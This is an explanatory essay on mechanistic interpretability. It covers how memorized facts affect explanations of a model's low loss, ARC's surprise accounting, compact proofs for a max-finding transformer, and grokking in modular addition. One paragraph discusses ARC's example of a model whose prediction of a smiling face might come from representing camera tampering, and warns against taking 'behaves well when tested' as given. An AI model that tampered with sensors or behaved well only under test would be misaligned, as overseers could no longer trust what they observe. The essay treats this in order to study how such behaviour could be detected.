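# Memorized Facts in Mechanistic Explanations of Model Performance

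## What it means to explain a low loss

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the network arrives at its predictions, using its weights and internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Such a mechanistic explanation runs into difficulty when the network predicts well because it has memorized something arbitrary, such as the surname that goes with a famous first name. There may be nothing more to find inside the network than the stored fact.

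### Predicting the next token

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and an imaginary model with a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

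The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which stay the same for every input once training stops. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they change with each new text.

The standard design for a language model is the transformer. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, with one vector (a list of numbers) passing through the stack for each token position. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, called a "feedforward layer" in the textbook. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position.

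Attention moves information between positions. To update the vector for "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an attention layer compares that position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. "Chicken" and "road" would get large weights. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Researchers have found that much of the retrieval of stored facts happens in these layers.

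The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. Suppose the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss at that position is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits, if the text continues with "all", and −log₂ 0.08, or about 3.64 bits, if it continues with "that". A text containing one position of each kind would have an average loss of 2.41 bits. A model that divides its probability evenly among four words has a loss of 2 bits whichever of them comes next, and a model that is certain and right has a loss of zero.

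The loss does not depend on how the network arrived at its probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model can learn from prediction include "The square root of 4 is 2" and a sentence that identifies Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A network can lower its loss on either sentence by putting more probability on the right ending, although the first ending is a matter of arithmetic and the second is a matter of literary history.

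### Three questions about a trained network

Suppose a network puts a high probability on "Virginia" at the end of the Woolf sentence. Someone who asks why may want to know how the network computed this answer. An explanation would trace that one computation, perhaps from attention layers that bring the book's title to the last position to MLP layers that raise the score of the author's name. Or the person may want to know why the network has a low average loss over all the text it might be given. Or they may want to know how training produced weights that do this.

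People often confuse why a model did something on a given input with why it developed that behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the two questions, and they think interpretability research puts too much effort into the first. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws on the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 distinguished the mechanism of an animal's behaviour from its development and its function. Researchers also divide their work along these lines. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe training and performance through coarse aggregate statistics. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Scaling laws, which forecast the final loss from the model's size and the computing budget, belong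 to learning mechanics. A scaling law can be accurate without referring to facts about Virginia Woolf or to any circuit (a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular task).

Memorized facts cause the most trouble for the question about the average. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group with no connection to the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, has stated this question precisely. ARC's *Competing with sampling* concerns the expected value of C(M(x)), where x is a random input, M is the network and C is a function applied to the network's output. If C measures the error of a prediction, the expected value is an average loss. Anyone can estimate it by running the network on many inputs and taking the mean, but that doesn't explain why the loss has that value. ARC wants an algorithm that derives the estimate from an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation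 may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person.

An average loss depends on both the network and the input distribution, which is the probabilities with which different inputs and their right answers occur. In the square root example, an explanation could establish both that the network outputs 2 and that 2 is correct, because arithmetic determines the right answer. In the novelist example, one may be able to show from the weights that the network outputs "Virginia Woolf", but one can't show from the same computation that this answer is right. If someone else had written the essay, the same weights would give the same output and the loss would be higher. The weights are good evidence about the training text, since training fitted them to it, but that inference relies on the network's history, which an account of the finished computation doesn't contain.

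### Stored answers, rules and their length in bits

A memorized fact is an input-output association that the network stores and that does not follow from anything else it has learned. According to a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on how language models recall facts, a task consists entirely of such facts if seeing the training examples doesn't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. A general algorithm is a computation that gives right answers on inputs the network was never trained on. Many tasks need both. Adding "s" forms most English plurals, but the plural of "child" has to be memorized.

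A correct output does not show whether the model memorized it or computed it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later outputs those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply.

Two more terms are easy to confuse with "memorized fact". A lookup table is a way of writing down a function as a list that pairs each input with its answer, with no rule connecting the entries. The Google DeepMind team points out that one can write any network as a table if the set of inputs is finite, so the existence of a table tells us little unless we also know whether a shorter description exists. An empirical regularity is a pattern in the data that an explanation takes as given because its causes lie in the outside world. The term describes a role in an explanation,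 while "memorized fact" describes what is in the network, so Woolf's authorship can be both. The frequency of "the" in English is also a regularity, but it is hardly a fact that a network stores one input at a time.

We can compare tables with rules by their length. If each of 1,000 inputs, numbered from 1 to 1,000, gets an answer drawn at random from four options, the list of answers takes 2,000 bits, because naming one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) use the general formula for random labels, which is n log₂ V bits for n labels drawn from V options. Clever coding will rarely shorten the list much, because there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible lists and far fewer short descriptions. Fewer than one list in a thousand has a description shorter than 1,990 bits.

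The same inputs could instead be labeled by a rule, with each label being the remainder when the input is divided by 4. The expression "input mod 4" has eleven characters, or 88 bits at eight bits per character, in a language that already defines "mod". With a million inputs, the list of random labels would grow to two million bits, but the rule would still take 88 bits.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that we understand observations when an explanation compresses them, and that purely random data are incomprehensible because they have no regularities to exploit. They add that compression alone is not enough, since zipping a document does not help anyone understand it.

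### The same training loss from a list and from a rule

A network trained on the random answers and another trained on the remainders may both reach a training loss of practically zero. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) reported that standard image classifiers fitted completely random labels perfectly, without any change to the training settings.

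Song and Ye add up the bits by which a network beats an even guess on each training example and call the sum "total memorization". This measure does not distinguish our two networks either, because each beats an even guess by 2 bits on each of 1,000 inputs and so scores 2,000. Telling them apart requires something besides the network and its training answers. Morris and colleagues use a reference model that approximates the source of the data, and count as "unintended memorization" only the information that the reference model does not already supply. If the reference model has the remainder rule, the second network's score falls to about zero, while the first network's stays at 2,000 bits.

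Morris and colleagues found that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per weight when trained on uniformly random data, which has no rule to learn. At that rate, our random list would take up about 560 weights. Song and Ye measured only about 0.785 bits per weight in their own small transformers, so the conversion depends a lot on the network and its training.

New inputs show the difference more directly. On inputs 1,001 to 2,000, a network that computes remainders can stay near zero loss. If the new answers are random, a network that has stored random answers can do no better than guessing evenly, which gives a loss of 2 bits per input, and it does worse if it is confident. Attri and Guth (2026) observed this in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true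 labels and once with random ones. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures. On unseen pictures, each network grew more confident while the networks increasingly disagreed with one another, and accuracy stayed near chance. With true labels, disagreement remained low throughout.

The two networks therefore need different explanations. For the network that learned the rule, one can hope to show that its steps compute a remainder, which would explain the low loss on all 1,000 inputs at once. For the other network, any account of why its answers are right needs a source for the 2,000 bits. The table does not explain both networks just because it reproduces both sets of outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps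 match as well. A table of remainders has only behavioural faithfulness to the network that computes them.

The table may fail the second test even for the network trained on random answers. Attri and Guth found that as they enlarged the training set, the network needed fewer presentations of each randomly labelled picture to memorize it. If the network stored each pair separately, that number should not depend on how many unrelated examples were in the set. With batch size and learning rate fixed, the effect persisted when they replaced the pictures with random pixels. They did not find the mechanism, but their result is evidence against treating the contents of a table as a description of how the network stores them.

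### Four ways to treat a stored fact

An explanation of a low average loss can do one of four things with the facts on which that loss depends.

- **Derive them.** The explanation shows that the fact follows from something else, as the square root of 4 follows from arithmetic. For answers drawn at random there is nothing to derive them from. One can still try to derive from the weights that the network outputs the stored answer, which is a separate task and may be a hard one.
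- **List them.** The explanation includes every entry, and its length grows accordingly. In the example that means 2,000 bits, which count against the explanation under surprise accounting, ARC's score for explanations.
- **Take them as given.** The table becomes a premise, an empirical regularity, and the explanation has only to show how the network makes use of it. Biderman and colleagues observe that every scientific theory must choose what to treat as primitive, and that a deeper theory may later explain it. The difficulty is to say which choices are legitimate.
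- **Summarize them statistically.** The explanation replaces the entries by a probability distribution or a few statistics. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that pushes an approximate distribution through a network without running it on any particular input, and for wide networks its estimates were significantly better than those from random sampling. Those networks had random weights, however, and so no facts to lose.

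Suppose a summary of the network in the example records only that each of the four answers occurs a quarter of the time, and treats answers as independent of inputs. From this summary, we would predict that the network is right on about 250 of the 1,000 inputs, but it is right on all of them. The loss is low because the network pairs each input with the correct answer, so a summary that omits this pairing can't explain the low loss.

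The choice among these treatments matters for safety because it is easy to take things as given. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a model that often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. It may do so because its internal computation represents a person standing there, or because it represents someone tampering with the camera to show a picture of a face. ARC requires an explanation specific enough to distinguish the two. An explanation that only recorded the prediction as a pattern in the data would be the same in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. "The model behaves well when tested" is also a pattern that anyone can observe and record. A theory that lets an explanation take "Obama" after "Barack" as given therefore needs a reason not to let it take good behaviour as given too.

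## A transformer that finds the largest number: measuring how good an explanation is

An explanation of good performance is easiest to test on a task that involves no facts about the world. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such a task, in which a small transformer reads four whole numbers and outputs the largest. The paper gives computer-assisted proofs that the network is accurate, and compares them by length and by the accuracy they guarantee. ARC, which funded the project, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposed another kind of explanation, scored in bits, and the score implies an answer to when a lookup table is good enough.

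### How the network finds the largest number

Each of the four numbers lies between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, all equally likely. The network has one attention layer, no MLP layer, and vectors of 32 entries. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%. The proofs are about accuracy, but extending the method to loss would take only a little more work.

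All 151 networks use roughly the same algorithm. At the last position, the attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The layer then copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to their weights. If the input is 39, 40, 39, 39, the 40 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 39, or about 53% of the total, so it should get the highest output score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy did not fall when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on position. The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this can only cause errors when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

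### Proofs from brute force to the shortest

Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the calculation's result can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

The brute-force proof consists of running the network on every input and counting the right answers. It takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy.

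The "cubic" proof, whose number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the input 12, 7, 40, 23, for example, the largest number is 40, and the network reads off its answer at the position of the last number, 23. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on this input if it is right on every simpler sequence that contains 40, ends in 23, and fills any remaining places with copies of these two numbers and at most one of the others, 12 or 7. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. If the network fails on one of the simpler sequences, the proof has to count the original input as an error even though the network may get it right, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 95.3%.

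The other 100 proofs do not go through every combination of three numbers. They use more of the algorithm, especially the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The table shows averages over the 151 networks for some of the proofs.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the internals | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
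| Cubic | Attention as a weighted average | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the growth of attention with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Also a one-component approximation of the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last three proofs take about the same amount of computation because Gross and colleagues found no short way to describe the copying step. In each proof, they still had to multiply out that step's matrices and inspect the entries.

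Shorter proofs matter more as the inputs get longer. For networks that read 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Why the shorter proofs guaranteed less

To shorten a proof, one replaces part of the network with a simpler approximation. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, the matrix of attention scores would have a single component. In the trained networks, the largest component is about 620 times the size of the second, so a single component approximates the matrix well. But the remainder isn't zero, so a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have.

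Allowing for several worst cases at once can mean allowing for situations that never occur. For example, one can find a lower bound for f(x, y) + g(y, z) by minimizing each term separately, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, even though y must have the same value in both terms. If g depends mostly on y, moving its average over z into the first term helps, because most of the dependence on y is then in one place. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it.

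A harder problem is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the part of the weights left after removing every known pattern. It is fixed, like the rest of the weights, and counts as noise only because nobody has a description of it. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each with its own leftover part. These leftovers mostly don't reinforce one another, but proving this requires either a reason why they don't or the full multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. According to slides on the project from the Topos Institute (2024), the error in the attention scores varies by about 1.8 within a row when computed exactly. Bounding it matrix by matrix gives a limit of about 97, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors stay small.

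Across all the proofs, more understanding went with weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same type it went with stronger ones. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better the closer a network's attention scores came to having a single component, although this accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the type with the clearest trend. Gross and colleagues compare the overall pattern to compression, which loses something unless the original can be compressed perfectly. They also take the weak guarantees as a sign of gaps in their own understanding.

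### No facts about the world

The proofs could be complete because the task defines both the input distribution and the right answers exactly. Every input has probability 1/64⁴, and the right answer follows from the meaning of "largest", whereas the authorship of Woolf's essay doesn't follow from the meaning of any words. ARC's methods also usually start from a well-defined distribution. The proportion of people who ask a chatbot for homework help, however, has to be measured, as an ARC researcher notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

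The brute-force proof is in effect a lookup table with 16.8 million rows. Each row holds the 64 output scores for one input, so the table contains about 2³⁰ numbers. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters that remain if we accept the proof's assumptions about structure. That count is also about 2³⁰ for the brute-force proof, compared with 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof.

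Brute force would work equally well on a network that had memorized a random answer for each sequence, if someone supplied the list of right answers. The shortcut in the cubic proof would not, because it relies on the fact that 12, 12, 40, 23 and 12, 7, 40, 23 have the same largest number, and random answers to these two inputs would be unrelated.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs in 2024, ARC agreed that the shorter proofs offer more insight. But it objected that a proof must account for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that there is no hidden structure is also notoriously hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but someone who treats the digits as random will guess one tenth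 and has no reason to guess anything else.

ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation is an argument in which one assumes no structure by default, makes a best guess, and revises the guess as structure is pointed out. The conclusion may therefore be wrong, but ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure will make it reliable without a worst-case bound.

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a network of the same design that reads ten different numbers instead of four. For each possible largest number, Wu worked out the distribution of the attention scores over random inputs, then of the attention weights, then of the output scores, and stored each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the values. The attention scores are exact apart from this rounding. In the later steps, Wu treated quantities as independent when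 combining them, such as the attention a number receives and what that number adds to the output when copied. The estimated average probability on the right answer was 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990. On ten-number inputs, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 91.4%.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because assuming that the network works perfectly would have given an equally close estimate. In a harder test, Wu added random noise to all the weights and compared the estimate with the measured value for 100 networks damaged this way. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. A lower bound can't be too high, and for safety purposes overestimates are worse than underestimates.

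### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound have different units, so it is unclear how much of one is worth giving up for the other. ARC proposed to measure the corresponding properties of a heuristic explanation in bits and add them:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term grows with the number of conditions the network must meet for the explanation to apply. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

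ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. A final gate combines two halves that receive the same eight inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so each of the 256 results has a surprise of 1 bit.

The explanation can start with the fact that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. All 256 total 106.25 bits.

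Next, we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves. At the inputs, wherever one half has a NOT, the other doesn't, while further along both halves have NOTs in the same places. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each match. The pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a final TRUE to 0.78125. This saves barely more bits than the description takes.

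Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating these seven matches takes 7 bits and completes the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, exchanging a circuit's ANDs and ORs and negating its inputs reverses its output. One half is therefore the negation of the other, so the whole circuit computes "X or not X", which is always true.

| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
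|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC could tell that it could stop looking for a better explanation at 23 bits because it had built the circuit. It chose one half at random, copied and negated it to make the other half, and joined the two with an OR. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization used to produce the behaviour. When the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

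### The score of a table of random facts

ARC applied the score to memorization. When a network has memorized facts, an explanation that uses how the network generalizes may have lower total surprise than a lookup table. If no explanation has a lower total, ARC considers the table good enough.

Of the previous section's two networks, one was trained on 1,000 random answers and the other on remainders. With no explanation, each right answer has a surprise of 2 bits, so the total for each network is 2,000 bits. A lookup table records, one entry per input, that the network gives the right answer. Each entry takes 2 bits, so a full table takes 2,000 bits and leaves no surprise. A table with half the entries takes 1,000 bits and leaves 1,000 bits of surprise, so the total is still 2,000.

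For the network with random answers, the table passes ARC's test, since hardly any random list has a much shorter description. But its total is the same as when the behaviour is left unexplained, so the table scores no better than no explanation. For the network that computes remainders, if someone can show from the weights that it does so, using 300 bits, the table fails by 1,700 bits. The table's result therefore differs between the two networks, even though they have the same training loss.

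Assuming the list of right answers as known doesn't lower the first total, because the surprising fact is that the network agrees with the list, and knowing the list doesn't make agreement more likely. Training produced the agreement, and to do so it had to select weights that give one particular combination of 1,000 answers out of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. That selection takes 2,000 bits of optimization, which equals the table's score, so by ARC's criterion nothing is left to explain.

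Finding out how the network stores its answers does not improve the score. Attri and Guth's results suggest that a network does not store random labels one by one, and explaining what it does instead would be a discovery. But that explanation would still need about 2,000 bits to show why all 1,000 answers are right, so it would score no better than the bare list of answers.

### Objections to the score

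Readers of ARC's post asked why noticing the OR gate should count as exactly 1 bit. The figure assumes that every gate is either an AND or an OR, with equal chances. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all were equally likely, specifying the OR would take 4 bits. ARC conceded that its reference class, the imagined population from which the circuit was drawn, was somewhat arbitrary. It called this an obstacle to a formal definition and had not resolved it. The choice of reference class also matters for memorized facts. Specifying "Obama" takes 15.6 bits if it is one of 50,000 equally likely tokens, but only 10 bits if it is one of 1,000 equally likely surnames.

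"Surprise of the explanation" could also mean several things: the length of the explanation when written out, the information it adds about the network's internal values, or the computation needed to use it. For the circuit, the first two are both 23 bits. The third can differ from them, since "run the network on every input" is a very short instruction that takes 2⁴⁷ operations to carry out for the largest-number task. ARC described surprise as the number of times an explanation "just 'worked out' for no apparent reason". One reader suggested counting the things that need to hold about the circuit, and ARC agreed that this was clearer in the example. ARC had meant its phrase to avoid double counting, since checking the output of a part that one has already explained should add no surprise. Applying the score to a real network is harder. Wu had not fully counted the bits used by the largest-number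 estimate, but strongly suspected that there were more than the network's parameters would justify.

Another reader thought the score resembled minimum description length, a method that chooses a model by minimizing its length plus the length of the data once the model is known. ARC replied that the basic idea is the same but the problem is different. Given 256 inputs all labelled TRUE, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting has to explain why a particular, complicated circuit outputs TRUE for all of them. The difference would show in a network that had memorized remainders, where "input mod 4" is an excellent description of the training data but doesn't explain how the network came to match them.

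ARC could check every case to confirm that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but nobody can do that for a large model. ARC addressed this by starting from a claim that sampling supports, such as "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs", and looking for the best explanation of that claim. The 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best, and it shows that the output is TRUE on all inputs.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

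ARC has since tried to fully understand some very small networks. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks it has studied longest read a sequence of random numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. ARC now equates an explanation of a network with a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning an estimate deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from examples. Full understanding requires an estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

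The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input, and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. The difference between its two output scores is a linear formula in each of six regions of the plane. ARC used 14 bits to check the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them, and 4 bits to check which of two coefficients is larger in four of the regions. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, and checking this took 22 bits. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that training applied. More than half of it went to checking two near-equalities that ARC did not derive from anything else.

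A network with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC thinks, with some doubt, that it more or less fully understands this network. The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that some of its neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a larger network by hand that reaches 99%. But most of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons remain unexplained, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the accuracy adequately. None of these tasks involves a fact about the world, so stored facts can't be the only obstacle to explaining a low loss.

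ARC has increasingly turned to an easier criterion, which is that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Even meeting this criterion for the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough, and ARC posed it as an open challenge. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still said the target "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

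Under the new criterion, an explanation can leave out arbitrary outputs that the estimation algorithm can recompute. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's 2025 progress update, gives the example of a function with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. Over the 1,024 settings of those ten bits, the output happens to be 1 in 49% of cases. The explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The algorithm then finds the 49% by running the function on the 1,024 cases, and if there is time for only 512, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. With memorized facts, however, running the network recovers only the answers it has stored, and its loss also depends on which answers are right.

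## Telling memorized answers from general computation in the same weights

A network can hold memorized answers and a general algorithm in the same weights, and its training loss may not show which it relies on. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, followed a small transformer that first memorized answers and later computed them. They could distinguish memorization from computation because they had first worked out the algorithm the transformer learned.

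### Addition on a circle

The transformer reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network has one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons.

The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

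The algorithm behind the jump treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Since a full turn leads back to the same point, the sum starts again from zero at 113.
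3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of c. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.
4. The network adds these cosines over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) to get the output score for c.

One frequency would not be enough to clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In the example, the right answer 7 gets a cosine of 1 at frequency 14, but the wrong answer 15 gets 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 make almost exactly one full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If the cosines at all five frequencies are added with equal weight, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

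The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with a sum of these cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the cosines left out was slightly hurting performance. When they blocked the cosines and sines between the MLP layer and the output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four networks with other random starting points used the same algorithm with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which the network combines the frequencies' contributions, in effect as votes, to produce the answer.

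### Restricted and excluded loss

One can write the network's output scores for all the pairs as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues computed the restricted loss by keeping the waves at the five key frequencies and deleting nearly everything else. This loss shows how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the five key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. They expected memorized answers to be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five would hardly affect them.

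| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

At epoch 1,400, the network does well on the training pairs even without the five frequencies, so the general algorithm can't be the reason for its low training loss. By epoch 14,000, the general algorithm does explain the low loss. During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network uses both memorized answers and the general algorithm in changing proportions, so the explanation changes gradually.

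The test loss drops late because the network still has its memorized answers after the general algorithm has formed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorized part acts as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm until cleanup removes it.

Whether an association is a memorized fact depends on the rest of the network as well as on the association itself. If the pair 100 and 20 was in the training set, the network's answer of 7 at epoch 1,400 does not follow from anything else it has learned. By the end of training, the network still answers 7, but that answer now follows from other things it has learned.

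The explanation of the early network is much less complete than that of the late one. The excluded loss identifies memorization by elimination. It shows that the answers do not depend on the five frequencies, but not how the network stores those answers. Researchers can also calculate it only in hindsight, because they need to know which frequencies the finished network will use.

### A table of 26,000 bits and a rule of 120

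Naming one of 113 answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of the 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits. The rule "(a + b) mod 113" takes fifteen characters, or 120 bits, and also covers the pairs that the network never saw. Adding those pairs to the table would bring it to about 87,000 bits.

Describing the network as well as the answers takes another 22 bits, which specify which five of the 56 distinct frequencies the network uses. Surprise accounting would add more bits for the conditions on the network's weights. Nanda and colleagues did not attempt such a count.

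The network could have memorized the full table instead of finding the rule. The table takes 87,000 bits, and the network's roughly 226,000 weights could hold more than that even at 0.785 bits per weight, the lower of the storage rates mentioned earlier. So something other than lack of space must have favoured the rule.

### Why training replaces a table that works

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training reduces

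cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its cross-entropy by making its scores larger and its probabilities more extreme, but this takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, the network can lower the total by strengthening the first and weakening the second, even when both give the right answer on every training example.

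Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, or there would be no period of memorization. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other correct only on the training inputs. Training could change only how strongly each table influenced the output. Test performance improved late when the fully correct table needed smaller weights and was slower to learn. When the two tables were learned at equal speeds, the test loss fell at once, and when the fully correct table needed larger weights, the test loss never fell. Since neither table computes anything, the differences in weight size and learning speed were enough to produce the switch.

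Each new training example requires larger weights in the memorizing circuit but not in the general circuit, which already covers it. Varma and colleagues confirmed this on addition modulo 113 by comparing networks that had only memorized random answers with networks that used only the general algorithm. There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorizing requires smaller weights than the general algorithm. They put this size somewhat below 1,500 pairs, which corresponds to a table of about 10,000 bits. The written rule takes only 120 bits, but training favors smaller weights, and a rule that is short on paper can still need large weights to carry out.

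From this account they predicted that a network could also switch back from the general algorithm to memorization. They took networks that had learned the general algorithm on all the pairs and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, even though the subset contained no new data or wrong answers. As they had also predicted, the critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy.

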